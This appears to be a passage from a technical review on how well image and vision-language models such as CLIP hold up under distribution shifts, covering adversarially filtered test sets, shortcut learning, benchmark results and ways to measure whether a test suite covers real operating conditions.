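Other work supports the first reading for text. Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both raised accuracy on RTA-100 by blocking several heads that respond to written words, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point.

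For ImageNet-A and LangAdv, Jia and colleagues infer from the lack of a pattern that the failures are diffuse. Switching off one head at a time can't establish that. If two heads both respond to the snow behind a shovel-shaped object, switching off either one leaves the other working, so neither looks important. Switching off groups of heads would be a better test. If a generated picture doesn't show a recognisable animal, no head is responsible for the error.

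The researchers also examined CLIP's features with a sparse autoencoder. On the three adversarial sets, they found more features with low label entropy, meaning that each responded to pictures from only a few classes. They interpret this as CLIP's normal features fragmenting, and think this explains the errors.

Label entropy also depends on the number of classes. A feature that responds equally to every class has an entropy of about 10 bits on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but 3.3 bits on LangAdv's ten. Jia and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. If they didn't, some of the shift would appear even if CLIP classified every picture correctly. A more direct test is to switch the features off, as Joseph and colleagues did for text on RTA-100. Jia and colleagues report no such test for the features they found on ImageNet-A or LangAdv.

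## Whether good scores carry over to other shifts: evidence from 2020 to 2026

SigLIP2 models did best on nearly every test set that Jia and colleagues used. They may be better at recognising objects in general, and so would also lead in conditions that the audit left out, such as snow or darkness. But their training may just have happened to suit these particular images, in which case we can infer little from their lead about how they would do in those other conditions.

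Both ideas fit into one formula. Let $a_{ms}$ be the accuracy of model $m$ under shift $s$, and write

$$\ln\frac{a_{ms}}{1-a_{ms}} = k_s + \lambda_s\, g_m + u_{ms}.$$

Here $k_s$ is how easy shift $s$ is for all models, $g_m$ is a general ability that helps model $m$ under every shift, and $\lambda_s$ is how much that ability matters under shift $s$. $u_{ms}$ covers the strengths and weaknesses that model $m$ has only under shift $s$. A few test sets are enough to rank models under every shift if the $u$ terms are small, but if they are large, a model can lead on ImageNet-A and still do badly in snow.

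### ImageNet progress on images collected for a purpose

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 networks on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical tasks. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%. They trained each network further on each dataset, with carefully tuned training settings, and then fitted a line through the results of the networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the task for each extra point on ImageNet.

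| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal in a camera-trap picture | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade eye disease in diabetics | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava | Diagnose leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellites | 0.00 | 0.05 |

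A slope of 0.11 means that a network scoring 83% on ImageNet should score about 1.4 points higher on camera traps than one scoring 70%. On cassava leaves, the expected difference is a quarter of a point.

Even the two steeper slopes are uncertain. With 19 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and the threshold is higher here because fewer than 19 networks were above 70%. All six correlations fall short of even 0.46. For the same reason, the flat slopes don't prove that ImageNet progress is useless for these tasks.

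A flat slope could also mean that a task is nearly solved, as with EuroSAT, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The eye-disease task still had room for improvement. Fang and colleagues retrained some networks with larger images, extra data and more varied image alterations, which raised agreement with the clinicians' grades by at least 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With these changes, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while ResNet-152, which is much deeper and does better on ImageNet, reached 0.890.

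An earlier study by Kornblith and others had found that networks that did better on ImageNet also did consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web. They repeated the experiment on one of them, CIFAR-10, and also got a strong correlation with ImageNet accuracy, so their method doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ. They suspect that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on other web photographs but not on images from microscopes, clinics and field cameras. ImageNet-A also consists of web photographs.

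Fang and colleagues trained every network on the target dataset before testing it, so the experiment doesn't directly test robustness. The camera-trap collection includes pictures from locations that are missing from its training set, but they used only the familiar locations. They also didn't compare the results with scores on ImageNet-A. They found that progress on one kind of image can leave accuracy on another kind almost unchanged, even when the networks train on examples of the second kind.

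Their last analysis gives some support to the idea of a general ability. For four of the six datasets, all but melanoma and EuroSAT, a network's average result on the other five predicted its rank better than ImageNet accuracy did. So the field datasets have something in common that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure, although they range from leaves to proteins.

### CounterAnimal: a test built around CLIP's errors

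Most shifted test sets from before 2021 were designed to expose the shortcuts of ImageNet-trained networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that these sets overstate CLIP's robustness, because CLIP was trained on different images and may rely on different shortcuts.

They built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for these. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 iNaturalist photographs of each of a selected set of ImageNet animals. They removed mislabelled pictures, pictures with several listed classes, and pictures in which the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the frame. They then labelled each photograph's background by hand as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water or sky. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and compared its accuracy across backgrounds. If the accuracy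 for an animal varied by more than 5 points, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as the "easy" group and the one with the lowest as the "hard" group.

The final set covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model correctly labelled 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

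This is a milder form of adversarial filtration, because it selects whole groups of photographs, including those the model got right. But the groups average about 159 and 132 photographs per animal, so a 5-point difference can easily arise by chance. Chance can't explain the overall result, though, because CLIP models that Wang and colleagues didn't use for selection also score 9 to 24 points lower on the hard group than on the easy one.

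ImageNet-trained networks also lose 8 to 20 points of accuracy on the hard group, so part of the drop comes from the photographs themselves being harder. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to these changes of background. Pairing each CLIP model with an ImageNet network with almost the same accuracy on the easy group makes the size of that advantage clearer.

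| CLIP model and training data | Easy | Hard | ImageNet network | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.94% | 48.74% | VGG-11 | 73.37% | 56.12% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | VGG-11 | 73.37% | 56.12% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 80.36% | 64.24% | ViT-B/32 | 79.84% | 64.36% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | ViT-B/16 | 84.97% | 74.98% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.29% | 79.90% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.12% | 81.47% |

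The largest deficit is about 7 points, for a CLIP model with the same architecture as the one used to choose the photographs. In the other pairs, CLIP ranges from 5 points worse to slightly better. CLIP therefore doesn't look fragile beside ImageNet networks on CounterAnimal, but it also doesn't have the huge lead it has on ImageNet-A.

The gap between models varies most across test sets for ResNet-50 and CLIP's ViT-L/14, which have about the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP leads by about 71 points on ImageNet-A, which kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and by 30 on ObjectNet, which wasn't filtered. Its lead is 4 points on the hard group of CounterAnimal, which was selected using a CLIP model. The three sets contain different subjects, so selection can't explain all of the variation, but the size of CLIP's lead clearly depends on the test set.

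### More data or better data

The CLIP results on CounterAnimal also help to separate the effects of size, amount of data and choice of data. For the ViT-L/14 architecture, the drops from the easy to the hard group are:

| Training data | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 17.59 |
| LAION-2B | 15.96 |
| OpenAI's collection | 15.10 |
| DFN-2B, strictly filtered | 10.22 |
| DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 9.39 |

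Training on five times as many LAION pictures reduced the drop by less than 2 points, but training on a smaller, more carefully filtered collection nearly halved it. Bigger models also had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for the largest model.

Filtering the training data may help against one shortcut and hurt against another. In the comparison from *SCAM*, keeping only the training pairs that CLIP had rated as good matches was associated with a much lower score on RTA-100. The collections differ from those in the table, so this is only a reason not to assume that "better data" is better for every shift.

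Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect shortcuts in CLIP. In their simplified model, a picture has one feature for the object and one for the background,

$$z_{\text{obj}}\sim N(y,\ \sigma^2), \qquad z_{\text{bg}}\sim N(\mu a,\ \sigma_{\text{bg}}^2),$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the class and $a=\pm1$ is the type of background. In nearly all training pictures, $a=y$. They prove that if $\mu\ge(\sigma^2+2)/2$, a linear version of CLIP gets roughly half or more of the pictures wrong when the background belongs to the other class. Matching pictures with captions gives no protection, because the caption "polar bear" goes with snow as reliably as the label does.

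The condition on $\mu$ is demanding because it requires $\mu$ to be above 1, which means the background has to be a stronger signal than the object. Yet Wang and colleagues had removed photographs in which the animal didn't fill most of the frame. Their experiment is more persuasive on this point. They fine-tuned existing CLIP models on pictures of nine classes, with each class on its own background colour 80% of the time, and then changed the colours. Training with captions gave no real advantage over training with ordinary labels.

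### Whether CounterAnimal measures backgrounds

Two later papers dispute that the background causes most of the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests CLIP models on CounterAnimal with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object and masks its surroundings. If the background caused the drop, masking it should close the gap between the groups. The gap stayed at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 for a larger model.

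*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, which hides groups of related pixels one at a time and measures how the model's answer changes. The paper attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size and confusion between similar species.

A vulture in the sky probably has its wings spread and is seen from below, while one in a tree is probably perched with its wings folded. Sorting vulture photographs by background therefore also sorts them by pose, and a model that fails on the hard group may be failing on folded wings. The hand-made labels record what is in the picture, but not which part of it caused the error. To separate these conditions, *Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a set of synthetic pictures that varies them systematically for each object, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

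*From What to How* (2025) even reverses the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers. It looks for pictures in which CLIP confidently names a class that isn't there, and groups over 220 such failures into four kinds: misleading visual cues, written words, names with two meanings such as "crane", and compound names such as "Egyptian cat". It measures how well a model's score for a class separates pictures of that class from these distractors. CLIP handled misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers, but was much worse with written words and ambiguous names.

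The disagreement with Wang and colleagues probably comes from the choice of pictures. The distractors include 50 known artefacts of particular datasets, whereas a CLIP model picked CounterAnimal's groups. The four kinds of failure also matter for coverage. For example, a photograph of a construction crane can be sharp, uncluttered and ordinary and still be misclassified because of the class list.

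### Curing one shortcut and feeding another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied what happens when pictures contain several shortcuts at once. They made a dataset, UrbanCars, by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding another object beside each car. The network has to classify each car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, and independently 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear at the same rates with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows. Only 0.25% of the training pictures have both a background and an object that don't match the car.

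The table gives accuracy on each kind of test picture, calculated from the reported gaps. CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another. The balancing method equalises groups of training pictures and needs labels identifying the shortcut in each picture.

| Training method | Same mix as in training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
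| CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the backgrounds fixed the background problem but made the network rely more on the neighbouring object, and balancing the objects had the opposite effect. CutMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy more than any other augmentation in the ImageNet-A experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. Here, it cut accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds from 82.3% to 51.6%. The networks and tasks differ, but someone who chose CutMix for its ImageNet-A score would have had no reason to expect this drop.

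In the top row, a wrong background lowers the standard network's accuracy by 15.3 points and a wrong object lowers it by 11.2. If these drops added up, accuracy with both would be 71.1%, but it is 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. When only one cue is wrong, the network can still use the other, but when both are wrong, they point to the same wrong class. A test set that includes odd backgrounds and odd neighbouring objects, but never both in the same picture, will therefore miss the most serious failure.

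Methods for detecting shortcuts automatically had the same problem. Some train a network briefly, on the assumption that it learns the shortcut first, and use its mistakes to find pictures without that shortcut. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the second object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, one of these methods, reduced the background gap to 4.2 points when it used the network from the first pass, but its gap for the second object more than doubled. Using the network from the second pass had the opposite effect.

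Li and colleagues found a shortcut of this sort in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often with the name of a carton factory. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every ImageNet validation picture, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors were other wrong answers, perhaps because the watermark also covers part of the object. CLIP's ViT-L/14 was also affected, losing 4.4 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too, so collecting more web pictures had not removed the shortcut.

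The evidence for a trade-off is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training ResNet-50's last layer on pictures with altered textures helped the model cope with unusual textures, but the watermark then increased its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures of each class, so the difference is three pictures. Over all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark grew by only half a point.

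Li and colleagues found some bigger trade-offs when they compared models with different training data. A ViT-B/16 trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, with only its last layer adapted to ImageNet, lost 20 points on artistic renditions, compared with 50 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. But it lost 10.4 points on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only model. When they adapted the whole network instead, the background loss fell to 4.4 points.

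Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut and another classifier to weight those layers. On UrbanCars, accuracy was still 90.8% when both cues were wrong. The method needs a list of shortcuts in advance, so, like a test set, it covers only the conditions someone thought of.

### When the test pictures are no longer unusual

A distribution shift is relative to the training data. A red fox in a cluttered garden may be unusual for a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs but ordinary for one trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. If the second network scores high on ImageNet-A, the reason could be that its training data included many foxes in gardens. The network would still be useful for recognizing such foxes, but its score wouldn't be evidence of how it handles a condition missing from its training data.

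Wang and colleagues, citing Mayilvahanan and others, say that CLIP's training data contains earlier shifted test sets, which makes it hard to tell which images are new to the model. An exact copy of a test photograph is the worst case, because the model could have learned it with its caption. Near-copies and photographs of the same kind of scene are harder to rule out, but training on them isn't cheating.

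A direct test of this explanation is to remove the training pictures that closely resemble the test sets and train CLIP again. If accuracy stays high, something other than resemblance must account for much of CLIP's advantage, which would support the idea of a general ability. If accuracy falls sharply, the old test sets were no longer unusual for CLIP.

CounterAnimal uses the latest photographs on iNaturalist, which older training collections are less likely to include. This partly protects it against overlap with training data, but the protection weakens as developers gather new data.

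### NaturalBench: questions about pairs of pictures

*NaturalBench* (2024) extends natural adversarial testing from naming objects to answering questions. Here, a natural adversarial example is an unaltered picture paired with a question that people find easy and models get wrong.

Its makers started with captioned photographs and looked for pairs that confuse CLIP and another model, BLIP-2. If $S(i,t)$ is a model's similarity score for image $i$ and caption $t$, the model confuses a pair when a wrong match beats a right one, for example when

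$$S(i_0,t_0) < S(i_0,t_1).$$

The makers found about 2,000 such pairs in one collection and discarded 800 in which a caption fitted both pictures. ChatGPT then read the two captions and wrote questions with a different answer for each picture. Two people checked every answer, and the makers kept a question only if both agreed. The English part has 7,600 combinations of picture and question, including those with pictures from a second collection.

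The test items come in groups of two pictures and two questions. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the answers right, but never all four in a group. The last column below gives the score expected if errors were independent, which is the single-answer accuracy to the fourth power.

| | Single answers | All four right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
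| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

OpenAI's o3 trails people by 37 points on whole groups but by only 11 on single answers, so scoring by group widens the gap. The older models do worse on groups than they would if their errors were independent, which fits the paper's finding that many models give the same answer for both pictures. This extra loss is absent in o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are from 2025, and newer models may well be closer to human accuracy.

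The makers say the test does not target any particular model, but they used CLIP and BLIP-2 to choose most of the photographs. Many of the tested systems process images with a CLIP encoder, so they may be at a disadvantage compared with systems that use a different encoder.

These results also show limits to what a classification score can predict. Molmo, a family of open models, gets 14.7% of the groups right with a small language model and 29.3% with a large one, though both use the same type of CLIP encoder. An encoder's accuracy on ImageNet-A can't account for that difference. NaturalBench partly measures comparison, counting and reasoning about which way people are facing, and it tags each item with all the skills needed to answer it. ImageNet-A has no such tags, so a user can't check how much of it is relevant to a given task.

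### A general ability and its limits

CLIP-style models show improvements on many shifts at once. The clearest example in Li and colleagues' results compares CLIP's ViT-L/14 with a similar network trained only on ImageNet. The figures are drops in accuracy from the matching baseline pictures.

| Shift | ImageNet network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 6.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Artistic renditions | 53.2 points | 6.3 points |
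| Altered textures | 61.4 points | 61.3 points |
| Mismatched backgrounds | 6.5 points | 3.7 points |

CLIP is 3 points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so better standard accuracy doesn't explain its smaller losses. We would expect such losses from a model with a higher $g_m$. SigLIP2's lead across the audit also suggests a higher $g_m$, as do the results for larger CLIP models, which did better on CounterAnimal and, in *From What to How*, on both ordinary pictures and distractors.

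The improvements are uneven, though. CLIP nearly eliminates the loss on renditions but barely reduces it on altered textures, so its performance on renditions is a poor guide to its performance on textures.

Scores on different shifts also tend to stop correlating when a model is trained against one particular kind of failure. Robust CLIP withstands pixel attacks but does worse on ImageNet-A and RTA-100. Balancing the backgrounds in UrbanCars made the network rely on fire hydrants. Jia and colleagues saw something similar between model families in their segmentation test, where misleading text hardly affected BLIP2, but BLIP2 did poorly on ImageNet-A and LangAdv. Test sets are therefore more reliable for choosing between general-purpose models than for judging a targeted defence, since a defence is designed to change $u_{ms}$ for one shift and can change it for others.

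Researchers could find out how large the $u$ terms usually are by predicting each model's accuracy under one shift from its accuracy under all the others, then checking whether this beats a prediction from standard accuracy alone. They would have to choose the images without looking at any model's errors, because filtering creates differences of its own. The regression by Fang and colleagues comes close to this test, but only for networks that had trained on every dataset in the comparison.

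Even if the $u$ terms were small, a user could only rank models for an untested condition, not predict their accuracy. Accuracy also depends on $k_s$, which nobody can learn without pictures of that condition. The CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used for selection recognised 71% of polar bears on grass and 17% of dung beetles on a person's hand.

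## What it would take for a test suite to cover real conditions

Testing how a model handles fog, or any other condition, requires images of that condition. How many conditions a test set must contain depends on which of three meanings "cover" has. A set can cover every combination of a fixed list of factors, such as weather and viewing angle. It can cover most of the images a system receives in use, in proportion to how often they occur. Or it can cover all the ways in which models fail, including future models.

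| What a covering set would contain | ImageNet-A | RTA-100 | LangAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of listed factors | Has no list | Has a list, but at most 0.2% of the combinations | Has a list, but the search concentrates on a few words |
| Most images met in use | No | No | No |
| Every way that models fail | Failures of two ResNet-50s | One kind of failure, reading the label | Failures of one classifier on scenes from the word lists |

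The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers of AI for aircraft to show that their data are complete and representative. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that data are complete if they span the combinations of operating conditions and representative if they follow the distribution set for them. They add that EASA's guidance doesn't specify how to quantify either property.

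### Counting combinations

Software testers call a circumstance that can vary a factor, and each of its settings a value. Weather is a factor, and fog is one of its values. A choice of values for $t$ different factors is a $t$-way combination, so "fog, seen from above" is a two-way combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the combinatorial coverage of a test set $T$ as

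$$\text{Cov}_t(T)=\frac{\text{number of valid } t\text{-way combinations that appear in } T}{\text{number of valid } t\text{-way combinations}}.$$

One foggy picture counts as much as a thousand here, because the measure ignores frequency.

RTA-100 is easy to count because Azuma and Matsui fixed most of its factors in advance. Three styles of lettering, four tag colours and four pen colours give 48 kinds of tag. Each of the 100 kinds of object can carry any of the other 99 names, which gives 9,900 pairings of object and word. The total is

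$$(3\times4\times4)\times(100\times99)=48\times9{,}900=475{,}200.$$

A thousand photographs can contain at most 0.2% of these.

That is less serious than it sounds, since nobody expects purple ink on a green tag to matter much more for a frisbee than for a mug. Covering every pair of values is a fairer standard. With ten photographs per object and randomly chosen tags, the probability that an object never appears with a given tag colour is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. RTA-100 therefore probably contains about 377 of the 400 pairings of object and tag colour. But it can contain at most 1,000 of the 9,900 pairings of object and word, which probably matter more. A model that recognises a frisbee tagged "pen" might still misclassify one tagged with the name of something round and flat.

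Some factors vary continuously. Azuma and Matsui, for example, took their photographs from anywhere between 10 cm and 2 m away. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that testers have to divide a continuous factor into a finite number of values before counting it. Dividing distance into four bands would raise the total for RTA-100 to 1.9 million, and using ten would raise it to 4.75 million. A coverage percentage therefore depends partly on how finely the tester divides the factors.

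The prompts behind LangAdv have seven slots. Zhu and colleagues, who designed the template, print the eight weather words in their paper and leave the other lists to a supplement. If every slot had eight words, there would be $8^7$, or about 2.1 million, possible prompts for each animal. There are 21 ways to choose two slots and 64 pairs of words for each choice, so the number of word pairs is

$$\binom{7}{2}\times 8^2 = 21\times64=1{,}344.$$

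A single prompt contains 21 pairs, so 20 prompts contain at most 420, or 31% of the total. Randomly filled prompts would reach about 27%, because some pairs repeat and each counts only once. The search lowers the figure further by breeding prompts that share words. In the 2024 experiment, 61% of the misclassified pictures came from prompts with "green".

Under the same assumption, 64 well-chosen prompts would include every pair exactly once. At eight pictures per prompt, that comes to 512 pictures per animal, less than half of the about 1,280 that the genetic search produced over its eight generations.

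A single coverage score can hide such gaps. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a measure for simulated driving tests, adds up the coverage of single values and the coverage of pairs:

$$\text{Cov}(T)=\alpha\sum_d w_d\,\text{Cov}_d(T)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}}(T).$$

Here $\text{Cov}_d$ is the share of factor $d$'s values that appear in the set, the weights $w_d$ sum to one, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between single values and pairs. Twenty prompts could include all eight words for every slot but only 31% of the pairs. With $\alpha=0.5$, they would still score 66%.

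### How much pairwise testing misses

Testing every pair is a compromise that comes from ordinary software testing. A covering array is a short list of tests that includes every $t$-way combination, meaning every combination of values for any $t$ factors, at least once. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures, but warns that a fault may appear only when more factors combine. Pairs also matter for images. In the UrbanCars experiment, the network's performance fell much further when the background and the neighbouring object were both wrong than the drops from each alone would suggest.

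Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much such shortcuts miss by testing every combination of changes from a small list. For each of 1,500 questions about photographs, they made 20 degraded copies of the photograph, using blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast at four strengths each, and 20 copies of the question with typing errors and similar damage. They then gave four models the original, the 40 single changes and all 400 combinations of a degraded photograph with a degraded question.

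Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but failed on 155 of them (29%) under at least one combination of changes. Qwen3-VL did so on 170 of 658 (26%). Only about one in 200 combined tests failed, so these failures barely lowered average accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question had a few confused characters, but "brown" when both changes were made.

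Only four of the 400 combinations caused an error on that question. A random sample of 25 combinations would miss all four 77% of the time, and the 25 combinations at maximum strength included none of them either. Of all the questions that passed those 25 severe tests, between 11% and 14% failed on at least one other combination, so passing the most severe tests doesn't guarantee passing milder ones.

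Covering arrays did slightly better than random choice. With four factors (type and strength of image damage, type and strength of text damage), 25 tests are enough to include every pair of values. Wan and Wang built 64 such arrays. The table shows the share of the vulnerable questions that each method exposed with 25 tests per question.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
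| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Where three other models had failed most | 80% | 80% |

A set can therefore have complete pairwise coverage and still miss almost half of the questions on which a model is vulnerable. For example, the array combines blur with keyboard errors, but not at every one of the 16 combinations of strength.

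The experiment used synthetic damage and open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages don't apply to natural adversarial examples. A small language model graded every answer that didn't exactly match a reference answer. Wan and Wang reran the recorded Qwen failures, and about 90% failed again. They also reviewed 71 of the more doubtful failures by hand and judged 57 (80%) valid. Grading errors could shrink the gap somewhat but are unlikely to close it.

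### Factors that nobody listed

Even a set with all 400 combinations would cover only the conditions on its list. When Wan and Wang kept only three of the five types of image damage and three of the five types of text damage, the smaller list exposed about three-fifths of the questions that the full list did. Adding a sixth type would presumably expose more.

The prompt template of Zhu and colleagues has no slot for the time of day, so someone could report full coverage from a search that included no prompts for pictures taken at night. Azuma and Matsui do not list the lighting, the background or the tag's position on the object, which presumably vary a little by accident from one photograph to the next.

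Researchers in automated driving have a way to measure this problem. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage defined by De Gelder and others. The first is how much of the listed domain appears in the recorded driving data, and the second is how much of the data the list describes. A team could apply the second measure to images by drawing 500 at random from a camera and asking people whether the list has a value for everything that makes each one difficult. If 60 show glare on the lens and the list doesn't include glare, it fails to describe at least 12% of the images.

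The first kind of measure is undefined for ImageNet-A because its makers worked without a list. Someone could add labels afterwards, as the 2021 cropping experiment did for object size. Another option is to measure coverage without named factors, by treating each example as a point in space and measuring how much of the space the points fill. Stefani and colleagues review several such methods. One draws the smallest convex shape around all the points, but new examples inside that shape don't raise the score, and the method becomes impractical in many dimensions. For photographs, the positions would also have to come from a network's vectors. As with the FID score for ImageNet-A, a network that misidentifies what is in a picture may put it in the wrong place.

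### Matching the frequencies of use

A list of combinations doesn't show how often each occurs, and measured accuracy depends on those frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an invented classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Customers in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, would see an accuracy of 90.7%.

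The frequencies can also decide which of two models is better. Divide the images in use into ordinary and hard ones, and let $h$ be the share of hard ones. The sum over conditions then has two terms:

$$A_{\text{use}}=(1-h)\,a_{\text{ordinary}}+h\,a_{\text{hard}}.$$

Suppose model A gets 90% of the ordinary images and 30% of the hard ones right, and model B gets 85% and 60%.

| Share of hard images | Model A | Model B |
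|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 5% | 87.0% | 83.8% |
| 14.3% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |

A and B are equal when $90-60h=85-25h$, which gives $h=1/7$. A is the better choice below about 14%, and B is better above it. A test made only of hard images corresponds to the last row, so B will always score higher on it. ImageNet-A, RTA-100 and LangAdv don't measure how common their images are in any particular use, so a user can't work out from their scores whether the share of hard images in that use is above or below 14%.

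If a team knows the frequencies, it can check a test set against them. Stefani and colleagues recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one factor is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of value $x$ in use and $Q(x)$ its share in the test set. It is zero when the shares agree. Take the harbour camera with fog in 40% of its images and a test set with fog in 5%. The divergence is $0.4\ln 8+0.6\ln(0.6/0.95)\approx0.56$. They suggest treating anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure, though they stress that their thresholds are guidance and not regulatory limits. If the set had no foggy images at all, the divergence would be infinite, so they replace a zero share with one in a million.

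Checking one factor at a time can miss combinations. A test set could have the right amount of fog and the right number of night scenes but no foggy nights, even if foggy nights made up 12% of the images a model receives in use. Stefani and colleagues therefore check pairs of factors in a separate step, after checking how often each factor occurs.

A mismatch between the conditions in a test set and those in use can sometimes be corrected. If each test image is labelled with its condition, you can compute accuracy per condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use. This usually makes the estimate less certain. Suppose a set of 1,000 images includes 50 foggy ones, and the model gets 50% of those and 90% of the others right. For a harbour where 40% of images are foggy, the reweighted accuracy is 74%, with a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, because the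 50 foggy images determine 40% of the result. A random sample of 1,000 images from the harbour would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Reweighting doesn't help with ImageNet-A, because any foggy images in it are only those that two networks got wrong.

### What the absence of a condition tells us

A random sample from use also gives information about conditions that are missing from it. If a condition makes up a share $\pi$ of the images, the chance that $n$ independent random images include none of it is $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

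$$(1-\pi)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a random sample of 1,000 images contains no snow, we can be 95% confident that snow appears in less than 0.3% of the images it was drawn from. Failing on every snowy image would then lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Even so, a system that processes a million images a day could meet nearly 3,000 snowy ones, and a rare failure can do serious harm. The sampled images must also be independent and come from the whole period of use, because a thousand frames recorded on one July afternoon don't show what conditions are like in January.

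The bound also applies only to one condition named beforehand, and many rare conditions can add up. A standard estimate of the unseen conditions' combined share, from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of conditions seen exactly once divided by $n$. If 40 conditions each appear once in 1,000 images, the unseen ones together account for about 4% of use, more than ten times the bound for any single one.

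No such bound follows from a filtered set. Let $s_c$ be the chance that a downloaded photograph showing condition $c$ survives the filter and the selection by hand. The condition's share of the test set is then

$$q_c=\frac{\pi_c\,s_c}{\sum_k \pi_k\,s_k}.$$

If $q_c$ is zero, the condition may be rare, the filter networks may have classified every example of it correctly, or people may have rejected the pictures because they couldn't make out the object. Snow could appear in 20% of the downloads and still be absent from the test set. Filtering can also inflate a rare condition. If 1% of the downloads show a certain kind of clutter and 10% of those pass the filter, while only 0.1% of the other images pass, clutter will appear in about half of the test set.

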